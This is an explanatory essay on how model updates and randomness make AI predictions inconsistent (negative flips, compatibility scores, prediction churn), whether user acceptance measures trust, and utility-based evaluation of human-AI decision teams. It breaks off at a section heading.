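# Inconsistent model predictions, user trust and the utility of human-AI decision teams

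## Human-AI decision teams and how a model's predictions become inconsistent

In a human-AI decision team, a person decides a series of cases with recommendations from a machine-learning model. Examples include a doctor who consults a risk score before sending a patient home, a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending, and a driver who supervises a car that partly steers itself. The person benefits only if she accepts the right recommendations and overrides the wrong ones, and she learns from experience which are which. But developers keep replacing the model, which changes its predictions on particular cases, some of them from right to wrong, so what she learned about the old model may no longer hold. Researchers disagree about whether people respond by accepting fewer predictions, whether the team then does worse, and whether developers should give up some accuracy to prevent such changes.

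### The decision cycle

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, divide the team's work into four steps. A case arrives, such as a patient's record. The model recommends an action, which may be wrong. The person accepts the recommendation or does something else. Then she sees the outcome, and the team receives a reward that depends on what she did, what the best action was, and how long she took to decide.

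The last step is learning. Over many cases she builds a mental model, a belief about which cases the model gets right. She is trying to learn the model's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. She sees only a limited number of cases and remembers them imperfectly, so her mental model will be rough. Where she overestimates the model, she accepts predictions she should override (over-reliance). Where she underestimates it, she overrides predictions she should accept (under-reliance). Some researchers define trust as the probability that a user accepts the model's prediction on a given case (e.g. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg, 2023, *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*).

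Bansal and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical example. A doctor has to choose which patients to enroll in a support program after they leave the hospital. The program is expensive but makes readmission less likely. She uses a model that predicts readmission with 95% accuracy, and after a year she has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a new model that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. Nobody tells the doctor, so she keeps accepting the model's advice for these patients.

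Suppose there are 1,000 patients. The old model makes 50 errors, all on younger patients, whose records the doctor checks herself, and she catches every one. The new model makes only 20 errors, but all are on elderly patients, whose records she has stopped checking, so all 20 get through. Real errors are not divided so neatly, and real doctors miss some, but the same problem can arise if the new model makes some new errors on patients whose records she doesn't check. The harm at this stage comes from over-reliance. She may accept fewer predictions later, once bad outcomes have shown her that something changed.

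### Where inconsistency comes from

The readmission example involves a new model, but predictions can become inconsistent in several ways, some much easier for a user to notice than others.

The most common cause of inconsistent predictions is retraining on new data. Ghosh (2020), a researcher at Hitachi America, describes a system that recommends vehicle repairs. Given certain inputs, it correctly advises replacing a valve in the exhaust system. A month later, after retraining, it advises replacing a turbo speed sensor for the same inputs. A mechanic who remembered the earlier job would spot the contradiction at once. A doctor usually can't make this comparison, because the same patient record seldom comes up twice. She can notice that the model has begun to fail on a kind of patient it used to handle well, but only if she learns the outcomes.

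Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples and then again on 5,000, for three tasks: predicting reoffending, loan default and death in the hospital. The larger training set improved performance every time, but the second classifier was correct on between 40% and 76% of the cases that the first had got right, depending on the task and the type of model. The 40% was for hospital deaths. A model trained on 200 examples is a weak starting point, so that figure is better read as a warning than as an estimate of what happens to a mature product.

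A developer may also replace the model with a new version that is built or trained differently. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of a lender that grants a loan but would deny it after an update. An applicant who reapplies, or a loan officer who compares files, could notice the change. With a language model, a company can switch to a newer version by changing one identifier in its software, and the staff who read the output may never learn of it.

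Chance in training is a less obvious source of inconsistency. A neural network typically starts with random weights and processes its training data in random order; a number called the seed fixes these random choices. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of the image classifier ResNet-152 that differed only in their initial weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. Fixing the seed does not remove all of the variation, because the hardware also adds some, which is extremely hard to control in large distributed systems according to *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021). A person who works with only one copy cannot notice this variation. It becomes visible when two hospitals compare predictions from separately trained copies for the same patient, or when the developer retrains the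 model on the same data and deploys the new copy.

Language models can give inconsistent answers even without retraining, because they normally choose their words with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. A user can discover the inconsistency by asking the same question twice. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They varied the sure amount, put each choice to the model 50 times, and worked out the amount at which the model was indifferent. Between runs, this amount had a standard deviation of 0.002 tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash, about 0.03 for GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, and 0.312 for Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5 was therefore the least stable of the four, although the paper's text describes it as the most stable. The standard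 deviation mostly shrank across OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. A gamble of this kind has no correct answer, so the experiment measures how steady a model's choices are, not whether its answers change from right to wrong.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, but answers from commercial services can still vary because of how their servers process requests. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, checked for this by running several Gemini models three times over the same cases at temperature zero. The share of correct answers barely changed, with a standard deviation below 0.1%, but individual answers could still have changed between runs in ways that cancelled out in the average.

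Finally, a model may treat two nearly identical cases differently. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this too, by rewording the gamble or presenting the options in a different order. The answers of three of the four current models hardly changed, while the indifference point of Claude Opus 5 moved by 0.95 tokens when the two options swapped places. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across a family. Part of that drop is expected, because four independent tries at 97% would all succeed only about 89% of the time, but users encounter the inconsistency either way.

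She can notice this kind of inconsistency even when the model hasn't been updated, if two patients who look alike to her get opposite recommendations. It is harder to say whether this should lower her trust in the model, because it may be using a difference between the patients that she can't see.

### Counting the changes

Researchers compare an old model with a new one by running both on the same cases and sorting the results. For example, the old model might get 80 of 100 cases right and the new one 85.

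| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Old model wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The 10 cases that went from right to wrong are negative flips, and the 15 that went from wrong to right are positive flips. Accuracy rises by 15 minus 10, or five points, but that gain doesn't show how many flips of each kind occurred.

Prediction churn is the share of all cases whose predicted label changes. With only two possible labels, such as "readmitted" and "not readmitted", churn is 25% here. With more labels it could reach 30%, because the new model may replace one wrong answer with another on the five cases that both models get wrong. Adam and colleagues call such changes benign, and they focus on negative flips rather than churn as a whole because they consider negative flips the most disruptive to users.

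The compatibility score, which Bansal and colleagues introduced, looks only at cases that the old model got right and asks what share of them the new model also gets right:

compatibility = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model got right) = 70 / 80 = 87.5%

A score of 100% means that the update introduced no new errors. The missing 12.5% are the negative flips as a share of the 80 cases the model got right before the update. The same flips make up 10% of all 100 cases.

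Both figures are called the "negative flip rate", so readers comparing papers have to check which one each paper uses. Yan and colleagues divide by all cases, as does *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by only the cases the old model got right. The gap between the two rates grows as the old model's accuracy falls. Sheng and Lu tested the replacement of Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, two open models from 2024, on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. Llama 3 had answered 951 correctly, and Llama 3.1 got 277 of those wrong. The negative flip rate is 29.1% if you divide by the old model's right answers and 9.2% if you divide by all questions.

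Even careful authors can confuse a share of all cases with a share of the cases the older model got right. Yu and colleagues had language models grade how relevant a text is to a search query, and counted a grade as correct if it matched a human's. They write that the move from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini lost 28.0% of the older model's correct judgments, but that figure has to be a share of all cases. The older model matched the human grade on 56% to 60% of cases, depending on the test collection, so losing 28% of its correct judgments could lower accuracy by at most about 17 points, and accuracy fell by more than 20. As a share of all cases, 28.0% means that the update lost close to half of the answers that had been correct.

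Yan and colleagues also propose a relative rate, which divides the share of negative flips by the share expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. The expected share is the old model's accuracy times the new model's error rate. In the example it is 0.80 × 0.15, or 12%, so the observed 10% gives a relative rate of 83%. When Yan and colleagues trained one image classifier twice, the relative rate was about 30%, which means the two copies shared far more of their errors than the models in the example do.

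### What accuracy leaves open

Two models' accuracies limit how many cases can flip between right and wrong. Wang, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of the Ensemble*, prove that if one model has accuracy a and the other b, the share of cases that both get right is at least max(a + b − 1, 0) and at most min(a, b). The upper bound holds because the overlap cannot be larger than either set of right answers. The lower bound holds because the share of cases that at least one model gets right, which is a + b minus the overlap, cannot exceed 1.

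If the old model is 80% accurate and the new one is 85% accurate, the share of cases both get right can be anywhere from 65% to 80%. At 80%, there are no negative flips and compatibility is perfect. At 65%, there are 15 negative flips per 100 cases, compatibility is 81.25%, and the old model was right on every case the new one gets wrong.

Trained models differ this much in practice. Wang and colleagues retrained an image classifier and a text classifier on growing sets of data. The image classifier averaged 67.6% accuracy, and successive versions gave the same answer on 67.2% of cases. The text classifier averaged only 63.7% accuracy, but its successive versions agreed on 88.5% of cases. Part of this gap arises because the image task had about 100 labels, so two wrong answers rarely matched. But the text classifier was also more consistent in its correct answers, despite its lower accuracy.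 Successive versions were both right on 60.4% of texts, compared with 57.8% of images.

An update can also introduce few new errors, as language models from 2026 show. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash, Yu and colleagues found negative flips in only 2.3% of all cases, or roughly one in twenty of the previously correct answers. Accuracy rose slightly on one test collection and fell slightly on the other. In Sheng and Lu's test of Llama 3.1, accuracy also changed little, falling by 0.6 points, but more than a quarter of the previously correct answers became wrong.

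High accuracy narrows the range, because a model cannot have more negative flips than errors. In the readmission example, with accuracies of 95% and 98%, both models must be right on at least 93% of patients, and at most two patients in 100 can be negative flips. But these bounds don't depend on which patients are affected, and the doctor had difficulty because the new errors fell on elderly patients.

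## The case for keeping predictions stable on each case

The doctor in the readmission example would have been fine if the new model had stayed right on elderly patients. The basic argument for stability is that what users have learned stays true if an updated model still gets right every case that the old one got right. Adam and colleagues explain why this should matter to the whole human-AI team by tracing how a change in a single prediction can lead to a less useful model. Some parts of their explanation have much better support than others.

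### From a changed prediction to a less useful model

Adam and colleagues define trust as acceptance probability, the chance that the user accepts a prediction or works it into her decision. This probability depends on the case. If a model never makes mistakes on easy cases, a user can come to accept nearly all its predictions on those cases and stay wary of the rest. The doctor using the readmission model might accept 95% of its predictions for elderly patients and 30% for younger ones. If 40 of her 100 patients are elderly, she accepts 56 predictions overall.

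These probabilities come from the mental model she has built through experience, and a negative flip makes part of it false. Adam and colleagues say that this causes distrust, and that distrust makes the AI model less useful. They judge usefulness against a person doing the same work alone. The model helps if it makes the work faster or the outcomes better, and it can do neither if nobody accepts its predictions.

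The claim about usefulness follows almost directly from the definition of trust, because a user who ignores every prediction makes the decisions she would have made without the model. But the claims that users learn where a model is right and that negative flips cause distrust are about how people behave, and Adam and colleagues ran no study with users to test either one. They cite two earlier works to support the claim about distrust. One is a 2021 experiment led by Bansal, which tested whether explanations help people work with an AI, not whether updates make people distrust it.

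They did measure how often negative flips occur. They trained classifiers on 13 public datasets of images, text and tables, then added training data, retrained from scratch and compared the two versions. Averaged over ten random seeds, negative flips ranged from 0.5% of all test cases for handwritten digits to 12.5% for photographs of faces. They had chosen the amounts of data so that the new model would be clearly more accurate than the old one, so even updates that most developers would call a success can introduce errors on cases the old model got right.

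The argument that negative flips lead to distrust has a gap. Suppose ten of the doctor's 40 elderly patients have heart failure, the new model is wrong on all ten, and she finds out. If her trust depends on the case, she can stop accepting predictions for heart-failure patients and carry on as before with the other 30. She accepts fewer predictions overall, but this helps the team because the predictions she now rejects are wrong.

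The result is different if she loses confidence in the model's predictions for all elderly patients. Suppose she now accepts 50% of these predictions instead of 95%. Among the 30 patients on whom the model is still right, she accepts 15 predictions instead of about 28 and has to check the rest herself. This takes the team more time, and if her judgment is worse than the model's, it also leads to worse decisions. To lose confidence this broadly, she has to generalize from the cases that changed to cases that didn't. Adam and colleagues don't say how far they expect users to do this.

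A measure of acceptance would also not show a user's over-reliance before any distrust, because she accepts as many predictions as before until she notices the change.

Adam and colleagues say that reducing negative flips is worthwhile to the extent that a model's usefulness depends on trust. They expect changed predictions to matter less for prediction services that developers call over the internet than in medicine or finance. Bansal and colleagues are less inclined to make this exception, noting that similar problems arise when a company updates an AI service that other companies have built into their products. Even where user trust isn't involved, a programmer may have written rules around the old model's mistakes.

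### Updates that preserve what users have learned

Bansal and colleagues express the argument as a condition on updates, backward compatibility. The term comes from software engineering, where an update is backward compatible if it still supports older software. In a human-AI decision team, the user's mental model takes the place of the older software.

To state the condition, write m(x) for "the user trusts the model on case x", h₁(x) and h₂(x) for what the old and new models recommend, and A(x, u) for "u is an appropriate action in case x". An update is locally compatible with a user's mental model if, for every case x,

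m(x) and A(x, h₁(x)) ⇒ A(x, h₂(x))

An update is locally compatible if the new version is right wherever the user trusts the model and the old version was right. The doctor trusts the model on elderly patients, and the old model was right on all of them, so the new model's 20 errors on elderly patients violate this condition. If those errors had been on younger patients, the update would have been locally compatible even if the old model had got all 20 right, because the doctor checks the younger patients herself.

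Another doctor in the same hospital may have learned to rely on the model for different patients. A developer with thousands of users usually can't track what each of them believes, or give each of them a separate model. Bansal and colleagues therefore offer a stricter condition that leaves the user out. An update is globally compatible if, for every case x,

A(x, h₁(x)) ⇒ A(x, h₂(x))

A globally compatible update has no negative flips and is locally compatible with every possible mental model, so the developer doesn't need to know anything about the users. Bansal and colleagues concede that developers will rarely achieve this in practice, so they introduced the compatibility score to measure how close an update comes.

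Unlike the local condition, the score gives every negative flip the same weight, whether or not anybody relied on the old model for that case. Suppose one update makes all of its new errors on patients whose records the doctor checks, and another makes them on patients whose records she doesn't check. Both can score 90%, even though the second is much worse for her.

A developer could measure the effect of an update more finely by using the probability that a user accepts each prediction instead of the yes-or-no m(x), which Bansal and colleagues describe as a simple version of a mental model. Suppose an update causes 20 negative flips, and the doctor decides correctly whenever she doesn't accept the prediction. The flips would lead at first to about 19 bad decisions if they fell on patients for whom she accepts 95% of predictions, but about six if they fell on patients for whom she accepts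 30%. The developer would need records of how often users accept predictions on different kinds of cases. Many systems could log this, but the developer would have to decide which cases count as the same kind.

Compatibility protects what the user has correctly learned about the model but doesn't correct her mistakes, because neither definition sets any condition on cases that the old model got wrong. If the doctor has mistakenly come to trust the model on a group of patients where it usually fails, an update that keeps failing on them is still compatible.

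### Which changes do the damage

Wang and colleagues rank the four combinations of right and wrong answers before and after retraining by their effect on the user. In their example, a developer retrains a car safety system that detects distracted driving overnight. If the system is right on the same input both times, it is consistent and the user has nothing to react to. If it was wrong and is now right, they expect no harm to trust, because the user will see an improvement. If it was right and is now wrong, they call the change very severe, since it can damage both trust and usability. If it is wrong both times, the result is bad for the user but less serious in terms of consistency. They give no evidence from users for this ranking, and test their methods only on image and text datasets.

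The ranking is plausible on the whole, but it gives too little weight to cases that go from wrong to right, which also make the user's mental model out of date. In the readmission example, the new model makes none of the old one's 50 errors on younger patients, but the doctor keeps checking those patients' records because she has learned that she must. She was already catching all 50 errors, so the improvement doesn't help her until she discovers it. This is less harmful than a negative flip, since she is no worse off than before. But an update that only fixes errors can still leave the team no better off, and keeping the old answers stable doesn't solve that problem.

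Researchers also disagree about cases that both versions get wrong. Adam and colleagues treat a change from one wrong answer to another as benign. In *MUSCLE*, a paper on updates to language models, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) reject the assumption that such a change is harmless. A user may have developed ways of coping with the model's mistakes, and these can stop working when the mistakes change.

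Suppose the repair system that confused a valve with a sensor regularly recommends a new sensor when the valve is at fault, and a mechanic has learned to test the valve whenever he sees that recommendation. After an update, the system recommends a new filter in the same situation. Both recommendations are wrong, so accuracy hasn't changed and there is no negative flip. But the new recommendation doesn't prompt the mechanic to test the valve, so he may replace a working filter first.

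Echterhoff and colleagues conclude that if a developer can't make an answer right, it should at least stay the same, and they propose counting changes between wrong answers together with negative flips. Bansal and colleagues, however, consider it unfortunate that a new model trained to imitate the old one also picks up its errors. Both positions can be reasonable, because copying an error is a waste if the new model would otherwise have been right, but may help if it would only have made a different error.

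How much a change from one wrong answer to another matters depends on how regular the mistakes are and whether users have noticed the pattern. Such a change can't happen when there are only two possible answers, because a wrong answer can then change only into the right one. A language model can give many different wrong answers and many different right ones. Echterhoff and colleagues point out that two versions can both give acceptable answers that still differ, for example in how they summarize a conversation. They don't test their argument about coping strategies on users, so it is more a reason to investigate such changes than to prevent them regardless of the trade-offs.

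The mechanic's case also shows a weakness in measuring trust by acceptance. He rejects the model's recommendation of a new sensor but still benefits from it, because it leads him to test the valve. Adam and colleagues' definition allows for this by including predictions that a user works into her decision without accepting them outright. A researcher who only counts acceptances would record an override and conclude that the model had contributed nothing.

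### Is acceptance the same thing as trust?

Many psychologists would object that accepting a prediction isn't trust. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people use automated systems, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude. A person trusts an agent if she expects it to help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. They call what she then does reliance, which is a behavior. They draw on a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior if circumstances allow. In these terms, the doctor's mental model is a set of beliefs, her trust is the attitude she forms from them, and her acceptance of a prediction is the resulting behavior.

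Lee and See mention that workload, self-confidence, time and effort also affect whether people rely on a system. A doctor with 40 patients to see before noon may accept the predictions of a model she distrusts, because she has no time to read the records. A trainee who doubts his own judgment will accept more predictions than a senior colleague who has the same opinion of the model. People sometimes leave a system they trust switched off, because turning it on takes more effort than it saves.

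*Trust Us*, a conference paper on definitions of trust in AI, proposes that people weigh their attitude toward a system against the risk they perceive, and that this determines whether they intend to rely on it. A doctor might accept a recommendation to phone a patient next week but double-check a recommendation to send a patient home, even if she thinks the model is equally accurate on both.

A person's attitude toward automation can also be a poor guide to how closely they check it. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which some participants scored high on a questionnaire about complacency toward automation. In one condition, these participants detected 53% of the machine's failures, compared with 19% for the others, although high scorers would be expected to check less. The questionnaire measured a general disposition, not an opinion of that particular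 machine, so the result doesn't show that trust has no effect on checking, but it suggests caution about inferring one from the other.

Defining trust as acceptance still has advantages. A developer can count acceptances from a log without asking users about their trust. The developer can also calculate a separate figure for each kind of case, which a questionnaire about the whole system does not provide. Finally, the definition focuses on the team's decisions, and an attitude that never changes a decision has no effect on patients.

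A drop in acceptance after an update doesn't by itself show that users have lost trust. If acceptance falls from 80% to 70% in the month after the update, users may trust the model less, but they may also have had a quieter month with more time to check its predictions, or have become better at spotting errors. An experimenter can rule out differences in workload by randomly giving some people a stable model and others an unstable one, but a hospital that only compares the months before and after the update can't. Even the experimenter would learn only that changes in predictions reduced acceptance, and would need further measurements to show that they did so by damaging trust.

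Counting acceptances can also overstate how much people rely on a model. If the doctor already thinks a patient is at high risk and the model predicts the same, she accepts the prediction without relying on it. Experimenters can avoid this by asking for her own judgment first and then seeing whether she changes it, but this differs from how she normally works.

How much advocates of stability have to prove depends on the definition of trust. If trust means accepting a model's predictions, the model's usefulness depends on trust almost by definition, and advocates mainly need to show that negative flips make people accept fewer good predictions. If trust is an attitude, they need to show that negative flips damage it and that the damage is large enough to change what people do. Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance but doesn't completely determine it, so this change in behavior can't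 be assumed.

Lee and See also provide terms for describing whether trust is appropriate, which an acceptance probability alone doesn't show. Trust is well calibrated if it matches what the system can do. It has high functional specificity if the person distinguishes between the system's parts and functions, and high temporal specificity if it follows moment-to-moment changes in the system's ability. After an update, a doctor whose trust was highly specific in both ways would soon stop accepting predictions for the affected patients and change nothing else. A doctor with low functional specificity would trust the whole system less. Adam and colleagues describe users as specific when they explain how trust develops, but unspecific distrust does the most harm. Real users may be somewhere in between, and could learn which broad groups of patients a model handles well while still reacting too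 broadly when it fails.

The damage may also depend on what else the user knows about the system. Lee and See distinguish three bases for trust in a system: how well it has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. Research on trust between people suggests that trust is fairly robust when it has several bases but can be volatile when it has only one. Someone who knows a model only by its track record might therefore react more strongly to a few new errors than someone who also understands how it works and why the developer changed it.

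### How often right answers are lost

Even if negative flips damage trust, stability is worth much effort only if flips are common. Reported rates range from under 1% to over 50%, partly because researchers divide by different totals and study models of very different quality.

The highest rates tend to come from weak models. When Bansal and colleagues increased the training set from 200 to 5,000 examples, the compatibility scores for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, averaged 0.72 for reoffending, 0.66 for loan default and 0.40 for death in the hospital over 500 runs. The scores for neural networks were 0.53, 0.63 and 0.76. A score of 0.40 means that the second classifier misclassified 60% of the cases that the first had classified correctly. If the first was right on at least half of all cases, the second must have been wrong on at least 30% of them. A hospital would have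 had reason to reject such a classifier for its error rate alone, without comparing its predictions with the old one's.

Retraining a model with a different random seed can change many of its predictions, even without new data. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) further trained RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, on 13 standard language tasks with five seeds each and compared the resulting copies in pairs. When classifying the sentiment of film reviews, two copies gave the same answer on 98.1% of test cases. On COPA, where the model chooses the more plausible cause or effect of an event, they agreed on only 67.6%. The copies were right on 73.2% of COPA cases on average, but any two were both right on only 57%. Replacing one copy with another would therefore make about 16% of all COPA answers wrong that were right before, or 22% of the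 previously right answers, while average accuracy stayed the same.

Some of Zhou and colleagues' other figures can't be correct. They report an average accuracy of 98.8% on one task, which means that two copies must both be right on at least 97.6% of cases on average, but they report that both were right on only 90.2%. The COPA figures are consistent with each other. Across tasks, agreement tended to be higher where there was more training data (a correlation of 0.41), so a small training set may partly explain why predictions on COPA were so unstable.

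Sheng and Lu made the broadest comparison of actual releases. They tested five updates to open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, released from December 2023 to April 2025. The table shows what percentage of the old model's right answers the new model got wrong.

| Update | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | GPQA (science) | GSM8K (school math) | MATH (harder math) | HumanEval (code) | MBPP (code) |
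|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 29.3 | 41.5 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 29.1 | 29.4 | 8.1 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 10.1 |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | 28.3 | 30.2 | 23.6 | 55.2 | 23.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | 27.4 | 44.9 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 24.7 | 47.2 | 4.9 | 17.7 | 25.4 | 12.9 |

Accuracy rose in 29 of these 30 comparisons, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have approved nearly all of them. But the larger percentages should be read with caution. The old Mistral model had solved only 449 of the 5,000 MATH test problems, and the new one failed on 248 of those 449. On GPQA, the models' accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing. Many of the old right answers must have been lucky, and a new guess among four options will be wrong three times out of four. No user could have learned to rely on the old model for such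 questions, so losing those answers does little damage to users' mental models of the system. The HumanEval percentages are also uncertain, because they represent only 10 to 17 lost answers per update.

The losses were much smaller where the old model was already good. Qwen2.5 had solved 1,196 of the 1,319 school math problems, and Qwen3 got 31 of those wrong. One was about a teacher who gives five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students in each class who pay $15 apiece. The teacher earns $7,425 a week. Qwen3 answered $2,925, which is the result if you count only five classes from Monday to Friday instead of 25. A teacher who had used Qwen2.5 for such problems would have had good reason to expect a right answer.

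Negative flips may do less harm on cases where the old model already seemed unsure, because a careful user might have been checking those anyway. Sheng and Lu compared the old model's confidence on correct answers that were lost in an update with its confidence on those that were kept. On MMLU-Pro, when one lost and one kept answer were paired at random, the old model was less confident about the lost one 74% to 84% of the time, depending on the update, compared with 50% expected by chance. Low confidence was a weaker signal for code. The figure was 44% to 64% on HumanEval, and on MBPP it was 59% to 70% for four of the updates and 48% for the fifth. Even on knowledge questions, the difference in confidence helps users only if the software displays it or they can recognize the hard cases themselves.

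Fewer figures are available for the newest models. Yu and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash got about one in twenty of its predecessor's correct answers wrong, which suggests that a recent update can be fairly stable. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's Claude on pairs of engineering problems, one solvable and the other with a flaw that makes it impossible. Opus 5 solved 28 of the solvable problems and the older Opus 4.8 solved 24. Opus 5 solved six that Opus 4.8 had missed, and missed two that Opus 4.8 had solved. Those two problems are 8% of Opus 4.8's correct answers, but the sample is small.

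Two problems could easily be due to chance, because these models also vary from run to run. In the same study, Opus 5 correctly rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in three successive runs. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems of another set in every run, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them in all three runs, although their first-run scores were too close to show a reliable difference. The researchers also repeated two comparisons between versions about a day later, and only one of the differences appeared again. A negative flip seen in a single run of each version may therefore not be caused by the update.

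Some variation remains even at temperature zero. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that repeated runs with identical wording differed in correctness on 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. The 2.6% of right answers that Qwen3 lost in school math falls within this range, although the two figures have different denominators. Sheng and Lu ran the models on their own hardware at temperature zero and describe their results as reproducible, so rerun variation probably explains little of what they found. Such variation is a bigger concern for anyone comparing two versions of a commercial service.

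Rewording a question usually changes more answers than asking it again. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* reports a test in which four models from 2024 and 2025 each answered about 400 questions in seven equivalent wordings. With some randomness switched on, pairs of answers differed in correctness more often when the wording changed than when it stayed the same in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, answers from the open model Qwen3 8B disagreed 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% when it changed. People seldom phrase a request the same way twice, so they will encounter more inconsistency than a test with fixed wording suggests.

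Newer models still have this problem on questions that people find easy. Kelly and colleagues found that the five best models averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% when one success in four attempts was enough, so their failures had more to do with inconsistency than with a lack of ability. The questions aren't typical of everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries. But Adam and colleagues expect people to trust a model most on easy questions, where users are also least likely to check the answer.

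## The case for judging stability by the team's expected utility

A hospital installs a model that predicts readmissions so that fewer patients come back and doctors spend less time on records. On this view, accuracy and stability are useful only if they lead to better decisions or save effort. A developer should therefore judge an update by team utility, the value of the team's decisions minus the harm from mistakes and the human effort spent. Advocates of stability instead treat new errors on cases the model used to get right as the harm to prevent.

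In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) express this view mathematically. Most of them had proposed backward compatibility a year earlier, but the two views can imply that a developer should release different updates.

### When to accept a prediction

In their model of teamwork, the user either accepts the recommendation or ignores it and solves the case herself. A right decision adds one unit of utility and a wrong one subtracts β units. Solving the case herself subtracts a further λ units for time and effort, whether or not she gets it right.

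| | Right decision | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −β |
| Solve it herself | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

Let p be the chance that the model is right on this case, and a the chance that she is right if she solves it. On average, accepting is worth p − (1 − p)β, which equals (1 + β)p − β. Solving is worth (1 + β)a − β − λ. She should accept when the first is at least as large as the second. The β on each side cancels, and dividing by 1 + β gives

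p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

If solving took no effort, she would accept only when the model was at least as likely to be right as she was. The second term is the accuracy she should be willing to give up to save herself the work, and it shrinks as the penalty for a mistake grows. Suppose a doctor is right 90% of the time and solving a case uses up one unit of utility. If the penalty for a mistake is four units, she should accept any prediction at least 70% likely to be right. If the penalty is 19 units, the threshold rises to 85%.

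Bansal and colleagues assume that the user takes the model's reported confidence as p, is equally accurate on every case, and always picks the better option. They tested the idea on datasets with a simulated user of this kind, not with people.

### How a less accurate model can earn more

The rule divides cases into those where the user accepts the model's prediction and those she solves herself. The model's predictions on the second group don't affect the team's decisions, so their accuracy doesn't help the team.

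Suppose the user is always right when she solves a case, with β = 4 and λ = 1. Her threshold for accepting a model's answer is then 80%, and solving a case herself yields zero utility. One model is right on all 60 easy cases and on 30 of 40 hard ones, so it is 90% accurate. She accepts its answers on the easy cases and solves the rest, gaining 60 units. Another model is right on all 70 easy cases but on only 15 of 30 hard ones, so it is 85% accurate. She again accepts only the easy cases and gains 70 units.

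Bansal and colleagues looked for this effect by training some classifiers with log loss, a standard objective that rewards accurate and confident predictions, and others to maximize the team's expected utility directly. The simulated user always solved cases correctly. The penalty was one unit for a mistake and half a unit for solving a case herself, so she accepted predictions made with at least 75% confidence. They used data from two artificial problems and four real ones: two about credit, one about reoffending and one about death in the hospital.

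The most striking result was on an artificial problem, where a neural network trained in the usual way classified every case correctly and the team earned 0.854 units per case. A network trained for utility was only 90% accurate, but the team earned 0.911. The first network's confidence was often below 75%, so the user must have solved about 29% of the cases herself for no benefit. Reporting higher confidence would have been a better remedy than giving up accuracy. Since the first network's predictions were all correct, the team would have earned the full unit per case.

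Across all six problems and two types of classifier, expected utility rose in 10 of 12 comparisons, and accuracy fell in 11. But Bansal and colleagues also added up the rewards the team would actually have received, which they call empirical utility. This rose in only three comparisons, all on artificial data, and fell in all eight on real data. For a simple classifier predicting hospital deaths, expected utility rose from 0.694 to 0.760 while empirical utility fell from 0.800 to 0.765.

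They attribute the discrepancy to a familiar problem in machine learning, that improving one measure of performance can make another worse. Their formula for expected utility probably contributes to it. If the user accepts predictions that are made with 80% confidence and are right 80% of the time, the team gains one unit in 80% of cases and loses one in 20%. The average is 0.6, more than the 0.5 she gets from solving the case herself. But the formula counts only 0.6 when a prediction is right and −0.6 when it is wrong, so the average is 0.36. Training on this formula therefore pushes the model to leave such cases to the user, even though the team would do better if she accepted the prediction.

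This may explain an odd result with credit data from Fico, a credit-scoring company. The retrained classifier had low confidence in every case, so the user made all the decisions and the team earned 0.5 units per case. Bansal and colleagues take this as a sign that some decisions are better made without AI, because the original classifier's expected utility was only 0.487. But its actual reward was 0.575, so the team did better with that classifier than with the user deciding alone.

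They also searched directly for the simple classifier with the highest actual reward, using only two features of each case. On the real datasets, the largest improvement on new data was 0.007 units per case. The argument is logically sound, but these experiments give little evidence that developers lose much by aiming for accuracy.

### Why it matters where the errors fall

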